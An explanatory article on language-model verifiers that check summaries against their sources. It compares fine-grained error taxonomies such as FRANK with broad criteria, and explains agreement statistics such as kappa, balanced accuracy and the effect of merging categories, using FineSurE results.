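# Language models as verifiers of faithfulness: many error types or a few judging criteria

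## How a language model checks a text against its source

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write text that should be based on a source, meaning a document, transcript or data. For example, they summarize news articles, write clinical notes from recorded consultations, and compile answers from retrieved documents. Some of what they write has no basis in the source. Comparing every output with its source takes people a long time, so developers often give the job to a second language model, called the verifier.

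The designer of a verifier decides what kind of answer it returns. The verifier can pick the specific error type from a long list, judge the text by a few broad criteria, or answer yes or no. This choice affects how often the verifier agrees with human readers and how people can use its answers.

### Faithfulness and truth

A text is faithful when its source supports everything in it, and factual when what it states is true of the world. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two for summaries of BBC news articles. They say a summary contains a hallucination, the field's word for invented material, if any part of it lacks support in the article. Their definition allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the article. The allowance for inference is a large one, since careful readers differ over what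 follows from a text.

One of their articles covered the contest to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but did not give the year of the election. A model's summary and the journalist's own summary both put the election in 2016. The year was correct, but it was unfaithful to the article because the article did not contain it. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source.

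Maynez and colleagues also divided unfaithful statements into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent what is in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add what the source does not contain. In an intrinsic error, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, though the article named him as the likely main rival. In an extrinsic error, another summary gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Three trained annotators read each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually wrong.

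With the models of 2020, it seldom mattered whether additions were tested for support or for truth, because nearly all of them were both unsupported by the source and false. The distinction matters more when the verifier is a language model that has learned many facts. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to list the unsupported statements in summaries. The models tended to accept statements that were correct but absent from the source, apparently because these matched what the models had learned in training. They also flagged missing details as errors, although the researchers had told them to check only the facts present in the summary.

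Definitions of faithfulness differ. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of evaluation methods by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), counts omissions as faithfulness errors, whereas many verifiers leave them to a separate test. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions from background knowledge if they were true and improved the summary. That position is reasonable for a sports report but much harder to defend for a clinical note, whose reader takes each line as a record of the consultation.

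### The parts of a verifier

The first step in building a verifier is to decide whether it will label the whole text, each sentence, or each claim, meaning a single statement that a reader could check on its own. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split the summary sentences of two datasets into claims, without showing it the source, so that it would not judge the claims while splitting them. The sentences contained an average of 4.7 claims in one dataset and 5.0 in the other, so a single verdict on a sentence covers about five claims, any of which may be wrong.

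Checking an answer claim by claim is not always more accurate than judging it as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested both methods with the same four models, which compared answers with a reference text. Where the bad answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, checking claim by claim did at least as well with every model. Where the bad answers were labelled bad only because they were incomplete, judging the whole answer was more accurate with every model, by 7 to 16 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 7 on another. A list of an answer's claims does not show what the answer leaves out. The labels in this experiment were artificial (the good answers were exact copies of the reference), but the unit should still suit what the label measures. For faithfulness in the narrow sense, this favours checking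 claim by claim.

Next the verifier needs the source and a set of instructions. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) is typical. The model receives a scientific claim and five sentences of evidence, and must use only that evidence, not outside knowledge. It must choose "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence", which the prompt defines in one line each, and pay close attention to numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately". The ban on outside knowledge is meant to prevent the failure that Peisakhovsky and colleagues observed, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it.

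The output may be a bare label, as in that study, or a label with a reason. Where the reason stands is a small detail with some consequence. In the prompt from *DeepSciVerify* (2026), the model gives its verdict first and its reasoning second. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, a verifier for summaries, reversed the order: the model writes one sentence explaining the error and then names the category. A language model produces text from left to right, each word depending on the words before it. A reason that comes first can influence the label, while a reason that comes afterwards can only defend it. (The difference shrinks with models that work through a problem at length before they answer.)

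A language model can also describe errors in free text instead of labelling them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose this approach because they found that every fixed format lost information. In their example, the police in the source investigated the company Philips and let it carry on trading, but in the summary they ordered Amazon to cease operations. A description can show whether the error lies in the company, the authority or the order, which marking the claim as wrong would leave unclear. Descriptions are awkward to score, however, and the researchers needed another language model to match them against human-written ones. The best of the four models tested reached an F1 of 0.67, where F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports.

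Finally, the labels have to be combined into one score, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the labels. Song and colleagues use the share of sentences that the verifier marks "no error", so a summary with one clean sentence out of three scores 33%. *VERDI* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a single fabricated claim makes the answer for the whole text "no". In its example, a generated profile of a job seeker fails because one of its three claims has no basis in the résumé. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if all its claims are. For longer responses, it takes the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores for the claims, which low values pull down sharply, and requires that mean to exceed 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would pass on their ordinary average of 0.67 but fail on their harmonic mean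 of 0.42.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer clinical questions can back each claim with an exact quotation from a guideline. The verifier saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and labelled the claim fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. With the same verdicts, 97.7% of the claims from Claude Opus 5 passed if partial support counted as a pass, and 37.1% passed if it counted as a failure.

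### One summary at three levels of detail

In an invented example, the source describes a clinic that opened in 2019 and treats adults. The summary contains three claims about the clinic: it opened in 2018, it treats adults, and it is the largest in the city.

| Claim in the summary | Fine error type | Broad criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2018 | Wrong circumstance | Contradicted |
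| The clinic treats adults | No error | Supported |
| The clinic is the largest in the city | Not in source | Unsupported |

A single binary verdict on the whole summary is "unfaithful", and it would be the same whether only the date or all three claims were wrong. The clinic may well be the largest in the city, but that claim is still unfaithful because it isn't in the source.

An editor can decide how to fix a summary from the broad criteria alone. The editor corrects a contradicted claim using the source, and either deletes an unsupported claim or finds a second source for it. The fine label also identifies the mistake as one of circumstance, which in the FRANK dataset's seven-type scheme covers details such as time and place. This is of little use to an editor with one summary, but a developer with ten thousand might learn from such labels that a model keeps getting dates wrong, and could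 then look for the cause.

Fine labels also give annotators more room to disagree. One annotator may treat the opening year as a circumstance of the opening. Another may treat it as an attribute of the clinic and choose "wrong entity", which also covers the attributes of the things a sentence is about. Both would agree that the source contradicts the claim. Broad criteria also leave some unclear cases, but fewer. If the source had called the clinic one of the largest in the city, annotators could disagree about whether "the largest" contradicts the source or goes beyond it.

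### Measuring a verifier

Researchers evaluate a verifier by comparing its labels with human labels. Accuracy, the share of labels that match, is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose people have judged 90 sentences faithful and 10 unfaithful, and the verifier correctly labels 85 of the faithful sentences and 6 of the unfaithful ones. Its accuracy is 91%, but a verifier that labeled every sentence faithful would reach 90% without detecting any unfaithful sentences.

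Balanced accuracy avoids this by taking the share correct within each class and then averaging over the classes:

balanced accuracy = (85/90 + 6/10) / 2 ≈ (0.944 + 0.600) / 2 ≈ 0.77

Under balanced accuracy, a verifier that always answers "faithful" scores 50%, the same as guessing. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing between verifiers. In one of its examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a rule, and one model caught 76% of the violations while another caught 57%. The second model had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

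Their main argument is that a verifier shrinks the difference between two systems by a fixed factor, which is the share of errors it catches minus the share of sound items it wrongly flags. In the example with 100 sentences, the factor is 0.60 − 0.056, or about 0.54. If 20% of one summariser's sentences are unfaithful and 10% of another's are, this verifier will show a gap of about 5 points instead of the true 10. Balanced accuracy is that factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the verifier with the higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference.

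The measure gives each class equal weight, however few examples it contains, and this becomes a bigger problem as the number of labels grows. With 10 unfaithful sentences, catching one more would raise the result from 77% to 82%. If those 10 were spread over seven error types, the figure for a whole type could depend on a single sentence.

Measures of agreement start from a different concern, namely that two annotators will sometimes choose the same label by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

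kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also measure how well a verifier agrees with people, if the verifier is treated as one of the two annotators. In the example, people call 90% of the sentences faithful, the verifier calls 89% faithful (85 correctly and 4 wrongly), and the two agree on 91%. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11, or 81.2%, of the sentences. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.52, much lower than the raw agreement.

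Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It averages agreement over pairs of judgments and estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can also handle missing labels and treat some disagreements as worse than others. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is good enough to rely on, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

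Correcting for chance matters a great deal when schemes have different numbers of labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people labelling at random agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three, so raw agreement tends to be higher for the shorter list. Kappa removes that advantage, and merging labels can raise or lower it. But when one answer is rare, kappa can be low even though the annotators nearly always agree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, a related measure that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85. Unfaithful sentences are often rare too, so it is worth checking the underlying counts when kappa is low.

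Collot and colleagues consider kappa and alpha the wrong tools for choosing a verifier, because correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answers are known. This objection holds only to the extent that they are known. For faithfulness, the right answers are human labels, and Artstein and Poesio warn that annotators can agree with one another and still share a mistake. Kappa or alpha is therefore still useful for testing whether people agree well enough to set a standard, while balanced accuracy tests how closely the verifier meets it.

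A long list of labels is less likely to pass either test, but it gives more information if it passes both. A designer who wants a shorter list can either let the verifier choose among many labels and group its answers afterwards, or show it only a few broad labels from the start.

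## FRANK: seven error types and how well people agree on them

Several of the longer lists of error types derive from FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with human labels. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) objected that earlier studies labelled summaries only as factual or not, so developers learned little about what their systems got wrong. They treat the article as the truth, so they call a sentence "factual" if it is faithful to the article.

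### The seven types

The scheme borrows from linguistics the idea that a statement has three parts. The predicate, usually a verb, gives the event or relation. The participants are those the predicate needs, such as who acted and on what. The third part is optional details such as time, place and manner. Each part can be wrong, which gives three error types within a single statement. Two more types cover the connections between statements, and the last two cover statements that a reader cannot check against the article.

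The examples below, adapted from the FRANK paper, all summarize one short source. According to the source, the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To make the vaccine, scientists first worked out the virus's DNA sequence, then picked candidate vaccines, and finally ran successful trials. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

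| Group | Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Within a statement | Entity | A participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Within a statement | Circumstance | Time, place, manner or similar | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
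| Between statements | Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing | The Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
| Between statements | Discourse link | The order or logic connecting statements | Scientists have to show successful trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus. |
| Unverifiable | Out of article | The information is not in the source | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
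| Unverifiable | Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Some sentences fit more than one error type. The claim that the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 is an entity error if the reader would correct it by changing the vaccine. A reader who would instead keep the vaccine and write that the FDA had not approved it could call the same sentence a predicate error. Both readers know that the sentence is wrong, but they can't tell from the source which word is wrong.

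### How the annotators worked

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 250 from the BBC. Five systems summarized each article in the first set and four summarized each article in the second, producing 2,250 summaries. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read each summary one sentence at a time, with the rest of the summary in view.

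The annotators first judged whether each sentence was factual. If they judged that it wasn't, they named the error, choosing from the seven types and "other". They could choose more than one type if a sentence had several errors.

FRANK trained its workers and checked the quality of their work. A tutorial included at least one error of each type and corrected workers who picked the wrong one. Workers then had to score at least 85% on a qualification test. During annotation, they had to identify which of three names was missing from each article, and the researchers added some sentences they had deliberately damaged. They blocked workers who failed the name test or got fewer than half of the damaged sentences right. Bonuses for good scores reduced the share of workers blocked from 30% to under 10%.

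The labels show why a developer might want this much detail. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, an early neural system made errors in about 75% of its summaries, and about a quarter of those errors were grammatical. BART, a newer system pretrained on large amounts of text, made errors in about 24%, and coreference errors were the largest category, at a third of the total. A yes-or-no label would have shown that BART was better, but not that the remaining problem was often a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

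Only about 1% of errors across all the systems went into "other", so the list covered nearly all of them. It was less complete for later models. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined conversation summaries written by two large language models, GPT-4 and Alpaca. Roughly 38% of their errors were plausible guesses from circumstantial evidence, such as stating that Peyton is Cameron's daughter because Cameron calls Peyton "Honey". Such guesses made up 1% of BART's errors. The large models' summaries no longer contained grammatical errors. A broad criterion like "adds nothing the source does not support" would have covered the new kind of error without revision, though annotators might still have disagreed about which guesses to allow.

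### Two agreement figures

Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence is factual, measured over all 4,942 sentences. On average, 91% of the annotators agreed with the majority, which is less impressive than it sounds because the share cannot fall below 67% with three people and two answers. For the type of error, kappa was 0.39, and 73.9% agreed with the majority.

The drop from 0.58 to 0.39 doesn't measure how much agreement falls when annotators are asked for error types, because the two figures cover different sentences. The researchers calculated the second figure only on sentences that all three annotators had called not factual. This leaves out sentences where only some annotators saw an error, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the restriction may raise the figure for types. But it also leaves out the clean sentences, on which people agree easily, and this has the opposite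 effect. The number of labels and how common each one is also differ. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that even when three trained people are sure a sentence is wrong, they often disagree about the type of error.

Pagnoni and colleagues also examined cases in which two annotators chose one label and the third chose another. For most error types, the third annotator often chose "no error". This was especially common for coreference errors, where 69.7% of the dissenting labels were "no error". The typical case was a pronoun of the right gender and number whose antecedent never appeared in the summary. Annotators had just read the article and knew who "she" was, so they missed the error even though the instructions warned about it.

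The researchers blame the annotators for this rather than the scheme. That seems a little generous to the scheme, since a distinction is hard to use if trained readers keep missing it after a warning.

Annotators also often disagreed over whether an error was a wrong predicate or information from outside the article, and to a lesser degree they had the same trouble with wrong circumstances. The scheme is at least partly responsible, because it classifies some errors by which part of the statement is wrong and others by where the wrong material came from. An invented location, for example, fits both "circumstance" and "out of article".

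Later schemes use two separate labels. Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, first label which part of the statement is wrong, then label predicate, entity and circumstance errors as intrinsic or extrinsic. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *BUMP*, do much the same and drop FRANK types that might overlap with others, such as grammatical errors.

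Some boundaries were unclear even in the tidier version. Ma and colleagues asked crowd workers to take a correct summary and insert one error of a specified type. In 16% of the 693 edits, the error was not of the type requested. Workers often made this mistake with quantities. One worker who was asked for a circumstance error changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million. The researchers reclassified this as an entity error because the amount belongs to the drugs, though the worker's reading is understandable.

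Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Reference Matters*, had a related problem when they applied FRANK's categories to 4,000 dialogue summaries. Annotators sometimes found it hard to mark where an error began and ended, so the researchers had people write corrected summaries and used grammatical rules to classify the changes. They dropped the categories "out of article" and "grammatical", which have no clear grammatical pattern.

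### Do named types make the yes-or-no answer more objective?

Pagnoni and colleagues argue that breaking factuality into well-defined types makes the yes-or-no decision itself more objective. This is a stronger claim than saying that the detail is useful to developers. If it is right, a verifier might need the long list of error types even when its user only wants a yes-or-no verdict.

As evidence, they report that the majority verdict of the three workers agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. They contrast this with *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), where three workers reached 0.65 against expert labels and nine or more reached at most 0.74.

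The workers' majority vote agrees with the expert more closely (0.86) than the workers agree with each other (0.58) because voting cancels out individual mistakes. If each of three workers is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. A single worker would therefore agree with the expert less often than the majority does.

A bigger problem with the comparison to the earlier study is that the two studies differed in many other ways. Falke and colleagues had untrained workers label each sentence correct, incorrect or unclear, then combined the labels with a statistical model that accounted for how reliable each worker seemed. They compared the results with the merged labels of two people from their own laboratory, on 140 sentences. FRANK had a tutorial, an entrance test, continuous checks, bonuses and a different interface. It combined labels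 by simple majority and used one expert as the standard. Any of these differences could have raised agreement.

The summaries differed too. Falke and colleagues used only CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and they note that most of the summary sentences were correct. FRANK added the BBC articles, where 92% of the summaries contained an error. Kappa can be low when one answer is rare, and *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) gives this as the main reason for its own low kappas. If a panel and an expert agree on 95% of sentences, kappa is 0.72 when each calls 10% of the sentences wrong and 0.90 when each calls half of them wrong. A different mix of sentences could therefore produce a gap like the one between 0.74 and 0.86, even if everyone read just as carefully.

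The FRANK study doesn't isolate the effect of the error types on agreement. In a pilot, the researchers tried rating whole summaries on a graded scale, and agreement was lower, but this changed the unit and the scale as well as removing the types. A proper test would give two groups of workers the same sentences, amount of training and checks, but teach the types to only one group.

Workers decided whether a sentence was factual before they named an error type, so the types could influence that decision mainly through what workers remembered from training. Training may have had some effect, since someone who has learned that a wrong causal link counts as an error is more likely to look for one. But it did not stop workers from answering "no error" for coreference errors, where such an effect should be easiest to see.

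### What merging does to kappa

If people confuse certain types, an obvious remedy is to merge them. Whether this raises agreement depends on which labels are merged, as an invented example shows. Two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 sentences as no error, entity error or predicate error:

| | B: no error | B: entity error | B: predicate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: no error** | 60 | 3 | 2 |
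| **A: entity error** | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| **A: predicate error** | 2 | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 78 of the 100 sentences, the sum of the diagonal (60 + 10 + 8). Each uses the three labels 65, 19 and 16 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.65² + 0.19² + 0.16², or about 0.484. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.484) / (1 − 0.484), or about 0.57.

Merging the two error types turns the 12 sentences on which one annotator chose "entity" and the other "predicate" into agreements, which raises raw agreement to 90%. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.545, but kappa still increases to 0.78.

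Merging "no error" with "entity error" instead would be odd, but it shows that a merge can also lower kappa. Raw agreement still rises, to 84%, but 84% of each annotator's labels now fall into one category. The annotators would therefore agree on 73% of the sentences by chance, and kappa falls to 0.40.

The same table shows why FRANK's two figures are hard to compare. The method Pagnoni and colleagues used gives a kappa of 0.78 for the yes-or-no judgment, but only 0.20 for error types, which is calculated on the 30 sentences that both annotators called wrong. The kappa for all three labels on all 100 sentences is 0.57. Much of the drop from 0.78 to 0.20 therefore comes from leaving out the clean sentences, though someone who saw only those two numbers would attribute it to the error types.

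Merging categories lowered kappa in a real example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*. Two sets of answers to a question with the options "yes", "no" and "don't know" matched 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. Merging "no" and "don't know" raised agreement to 78% but lowered kappa to 0.39.

Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that any nontrivial table with three or more categories has at least one pair of categories that raises kappa when merged and at least one that lowers it.

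The reason is easier to see if kappa is turned around. One minus kappa is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Both quantities are sums over pairs of labels, so each pair has a ratio of its own:

ratio for a pair = observed disagreement between the two labels / disagreement expected by chance between them

The ratio for the whole table, 1 − kappa, is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual pairs. Merging a pair removes its disagreements from the calculation, so kappa rises if the annotators confused that pair more than average and falls if they confused it less.

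| Pair | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity and predicate | 0.12 | 0.061 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| No error and entity | 0.06 | 0.247 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| No error and predicate | 0.04 | 0.208 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| All three pairs | 0.22 | 0.516 | 0.43 | 0.57 (no merger) |

The annotators in the example mixed up entity and predicate errors about twice as often as random labelling would produce. They mixed up errors with clean sentences far less often than chance. (The exception to the theorem is a table in which all the ratios are equal, as they are when two people label independently at random. Merging then changes nothing.)

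Repeated merging can change kappa a lot. Warrens uses a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, with five categories and a kappa of 0.182. Merging neighbouring categories one after another raises kappa to 0.406, while a different series of mergers lowers it to −0.282, which is worse than chance. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the theorem to several kappas for three or more raters. These don't include Fleiss's kappa, the one used for FRANK, but the same averaging argument applies because Fleiss's kappa is also built from disagreements between pairs of labels.

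Some merger of categories will nearly always raise kappa, so a higher kappa after merging is weak evidence that the shorter list is better. Warrens warns against choosing categories on statistical grounds alone, because the result may be more reliable but make less sense. In FRANK, for example, annotators confuse predicate errors with information from outside the article. Merging the two for that reason would remove a distinction that an editor needs, because they call for different repairs.

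Merging the error types into FRANK's three groups would not remove the confusion either. Predicate and circumstance errors are in the first group and "out of article" is in the third, so annotators who confuse either type with "out of article" would still disagree. Discourse link errors are in the second group, but annotators sometimes took them for predicate or entity errors, which are in the first. Merging types also cannot resolve disagreement over coreference errors that some annotators miss, because those annotators mark "no error".

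Zhu and colleagues had 12 students, working in six pairs, label summaries of conversations with six error classes or "no error". They then recalculated agreement for the same labels with all the error classes merged into one.

| Pair of annotators | Kappa, separate error classes | Kappa, error or no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
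| 5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Kappa rose in all six pairs, from an average of 0.33 to 0.49. This comparison is much fairer than FRANK's because both averages come from the same people and sentences. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that learning the types makes the yes-or-no answer objective. These annotators were mostly doctoral students in language processing who had studied the definitions and practised on two trial tasks, but their binary agreement was still only moderate. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on a label for 99.7% of the sentences, so careful readers could resolve many of the differences.

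Starting with a short list of error types doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers marked summaries for two broad types, extrinsic and intrinsic. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, 0.19 for intrinsic errors, and 0.53 for errors of any kind. All three are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

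### Merging after the verdict and merging in the prompt

All the calculations so far keep the original labels and group them later. With a language model as the verifier, this means merging types after the verdict. The model picks a type from the full list, and the researcher then treats several types as one when scoring. Pagnoni and colleagues merged human labels this way when they tested automatic metrics against the three groups rather than the seven types.

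Merging in the prompt gives the verifier only a shorter list of labels, such as "contradicted", "unsupported" and "supported", with a definition of each. This can change its answers in ways that can't be predicted from the old labels.

Merging after the verdict is safer than merging before it, because it can be undone. One set of detailed answers can be scored with seven types, three groups or a binary verdict, whereas a verifier asked only for a binary verdict has to be run again to find the types. Merging afterwards also never lowers raw accuracy, since every match remains a match. Balanced accuracy, however, can fall. A verifier that labels two classes perfectly and misses every example of a third scores 67%, but merging the two perfect classes lowers its score to 50%.

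Merging error types in the prompt is justified only if it does something that grouping the answers later cannot. One possible benefit is fewer unclear boundaries between types, but this benefit is smaller than it first seems. If a verifier wrongly picks "entity" over "predicate", grouping the two together afterward already removes the mistake. The shorter list helps only if uncertainty about the type also affects the verdict on whether the sentence is faithful. For instance, a verifier might find that an error fits none of seven narrow definitions and conclude that the sentence is fine, when a broad definition would have covered the error.

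A shorter prompt could also help. Seven definitions with examples make every call longer and more expensive, and give the model more to misapply. Pagnoni and colleagues needed a tutorial and an entrance test to teach people their list, while a language model usually gets a line or two per type.

The labels that a verifier learns from would also be less noisy. Developers often put labelled examples in the prompt or train the model on them, and if people can't agree on the types, some of those examples will be wrong or at least arguable. *InFi-Check* (2026), which trains a verifier to name errors, notes that FRANK's co-occurring types may add noise to this kind of classification. Grouping the answers afterwards makes the scoring less noisy but doesn't change what the model has already learned.

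Another, practical reason to merge error types is that some are rare. *FRSUM* (2022) used FRANK's scheme to evaluate a summarizer but put coreference, link and grammatical errors into "other" because they seldom appeared. A verifier's score on a type with only a handful of examples means very little, yet the type's definition still takes up room in the prompt.

A list of error types may also help the verifier, by serving as a checklist of things it might otherwise miss, such as dates, pronouns and causal links. Ferracane and colleagues found some support for this. They had ChatGPT extract unsupported passages from summaries, using either one general prompt or a separate prompt for each error type, and then rate how well the source supported each passage. On summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, the separate prompts raised balanced accuracy on the yes-or-no verdict from 63.9% to 68.0%, and from 64.8%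 to 70.3% when the prompts included worked examples. On summaries by older systems, the gains were smaller, at 0.3 and 3.4 points.

However, part of the gain may come from the extra reading rather than from the names of the errors, because the separate prompts gave the model several passes over each summary and so more chances to find something wrong. The result also does not show how well the more usual design, one prompt with a long list of errors, would work. In the human annotation, by contrast, two fact-checkers first marked errors using only two broad criteria, misrepresentation and unsupported additions, and an expert linguist then sorted the errors into types.

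To separate the two kinds of merging, a researcher needs to have the same model check the same texts twice, once with the long list and once with the short one, and then group the long-list answers so that both sets use the same labels. Any remaining difference is the effect of the prompt. Comparing the short-list answers with ungrouped long-list answers would mix that effect with the easier scoring that comes from having fewer labels.

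## FineSurE: nine categories against a yes-or-no question

Song and colleagues ran one of the few tests close to this comparison, on the summary verifier FineSurE. They gave one model the same news summaries twice, once with a plain yes-or-no question and once with a list of error types. They grouped the error-type answers into "error" and "no error" before scoring, so the results show how the list affected the verdict itself.

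### The prompt

The model receives the source and the whole summary, one sentence per line. The prompt contains no worked examples and defines nine categories in about a line each: FRANK's seven error types, "no error", and "other error" for any mistake the seven don't cover. An entity error, for example, means that "the primary arguments (or their attributes) of the predicate are wrong".

For each summary sentence, the model writes its reason before the category and returns both in a machine-readable list. For the invented claim that the clinic opened in 2018, the reason might be that the source gives 2019, and the category would be "circumstantial error".

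The faithfulness score is the share of sentences marked "no error", so the other eight labels all lower it equally. The score doesn't change if the model mislabels a wrong date as an entity error, but it rises if the model marks the sentence "no error".

Omissions don't affect this score. In a separate prompt, the model gets a list of key facts and must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether each can be inferred from the summary.

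### Detecting an error and naming it

Song and colleagues tested the prompt on FRANK's summaries. The table shows how often three models of the time chose the same error type as the human annotators. The last row gives each model's balanced accuracy on the binary verdict.

| | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of article | 50.2% | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Entity | 63.7% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
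| Grammatical | 44.6% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Predicate | 41.9% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Circumstance | 38.1% | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| Coreference | 37.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Discourse link | 19.4% | 42.3% | 43.8% |
| **Mean over the seven types** | 42.2% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| **Binary verdict** | 86.4% | 91.8% | 92.0% |

All three models were much better at detecting an error than at naming its type, though the raw percentages exaggerate the difference. Guessing scores 50% on the yes-or-no verdict but only 14.3% on the type, which has seven options. GPT-4-turbo covered 73% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the verdict, and 33% on the type. GPT-4o covered 84% and 45%.

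The two GPT models did worst on discourse link errors, such as events in the wrong order, and next worst on coreference errors. Link errors are rare, with only 41 among the 3,885 labelled sentences that Song and colleagues used to train a smaller model for comparison, so the scores for this type are probably based on very few cases. These scores still count for a seventh of the mean, and without them GPT-4-turbo's mean would be about 46%.

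Some of the models' "wrong" answers may be defensible, since FRANK's annotators often disagreed with each other about the error type. The annotators could also give a sentence several types, while FineSurE's model has to choose one.

Detecting errors and naming them seem to be partly separate skills. Gemini 1 Pro scored 87.7% on the yes-or-no verdict, slightly better than GPT-4-turbo, but its mean accuracy in naming the error type was only 22.6%. It named none of the link errors correctly and only 3.8% of the grammatical ones. A developer who chose a verifier by its yes-or-no score could therefore get one whose error labels are nearly useless.

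*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) shows a similar gap on a different task. A language model looked for five types of hallucination in the step-by-step records of AI agents doing industrial work. It agreed with people on whether a record contained a hallucination in 176 of 224 cases (78.6%). In 141 of those cases both had found one, but they chose exactly the same set of types in only 82 of the 141 (58.2%). This comparison is cleaner than FineSurE's in one respect, because it tests whether the model can name the types only where it had already detected a hallucination. It is also strict, because a set with one extra type counts as a mismatch. The average overlap between the two sets was 0.75, where 1 means they are identical.

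### What the list did to the verdict

Song and colleagues compared five prompts using Llama-3-70B. The simplest asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the source supported each summary sentence. The other four used the nine categories, and some also asked for a reason, an exact quotation from the source, or both.

| Prompt | Errors caught | Faithful sentences passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
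| Yes or no | 91.9% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Nine categories | 90.1% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Nine categories, reason | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Nine categories, quotation | 88.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Nine categories, reason and quotation | 90.7% | 92.3% | 91.5% |

The plain question had the highest balanced accuracy. Using the nine categories as a checklist didn't help either. The best nine-category prompt caught the same share of errors as the plain question, but it wrongly flagged 7.9% of the faithful sentences, compared with 6.0% for the plain question.

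The nine categories didn't improve the verdict, even though the human labels should, if anything, have favoured them, because FRANK's annotators had learned nearly the same list before they judged the sentences.

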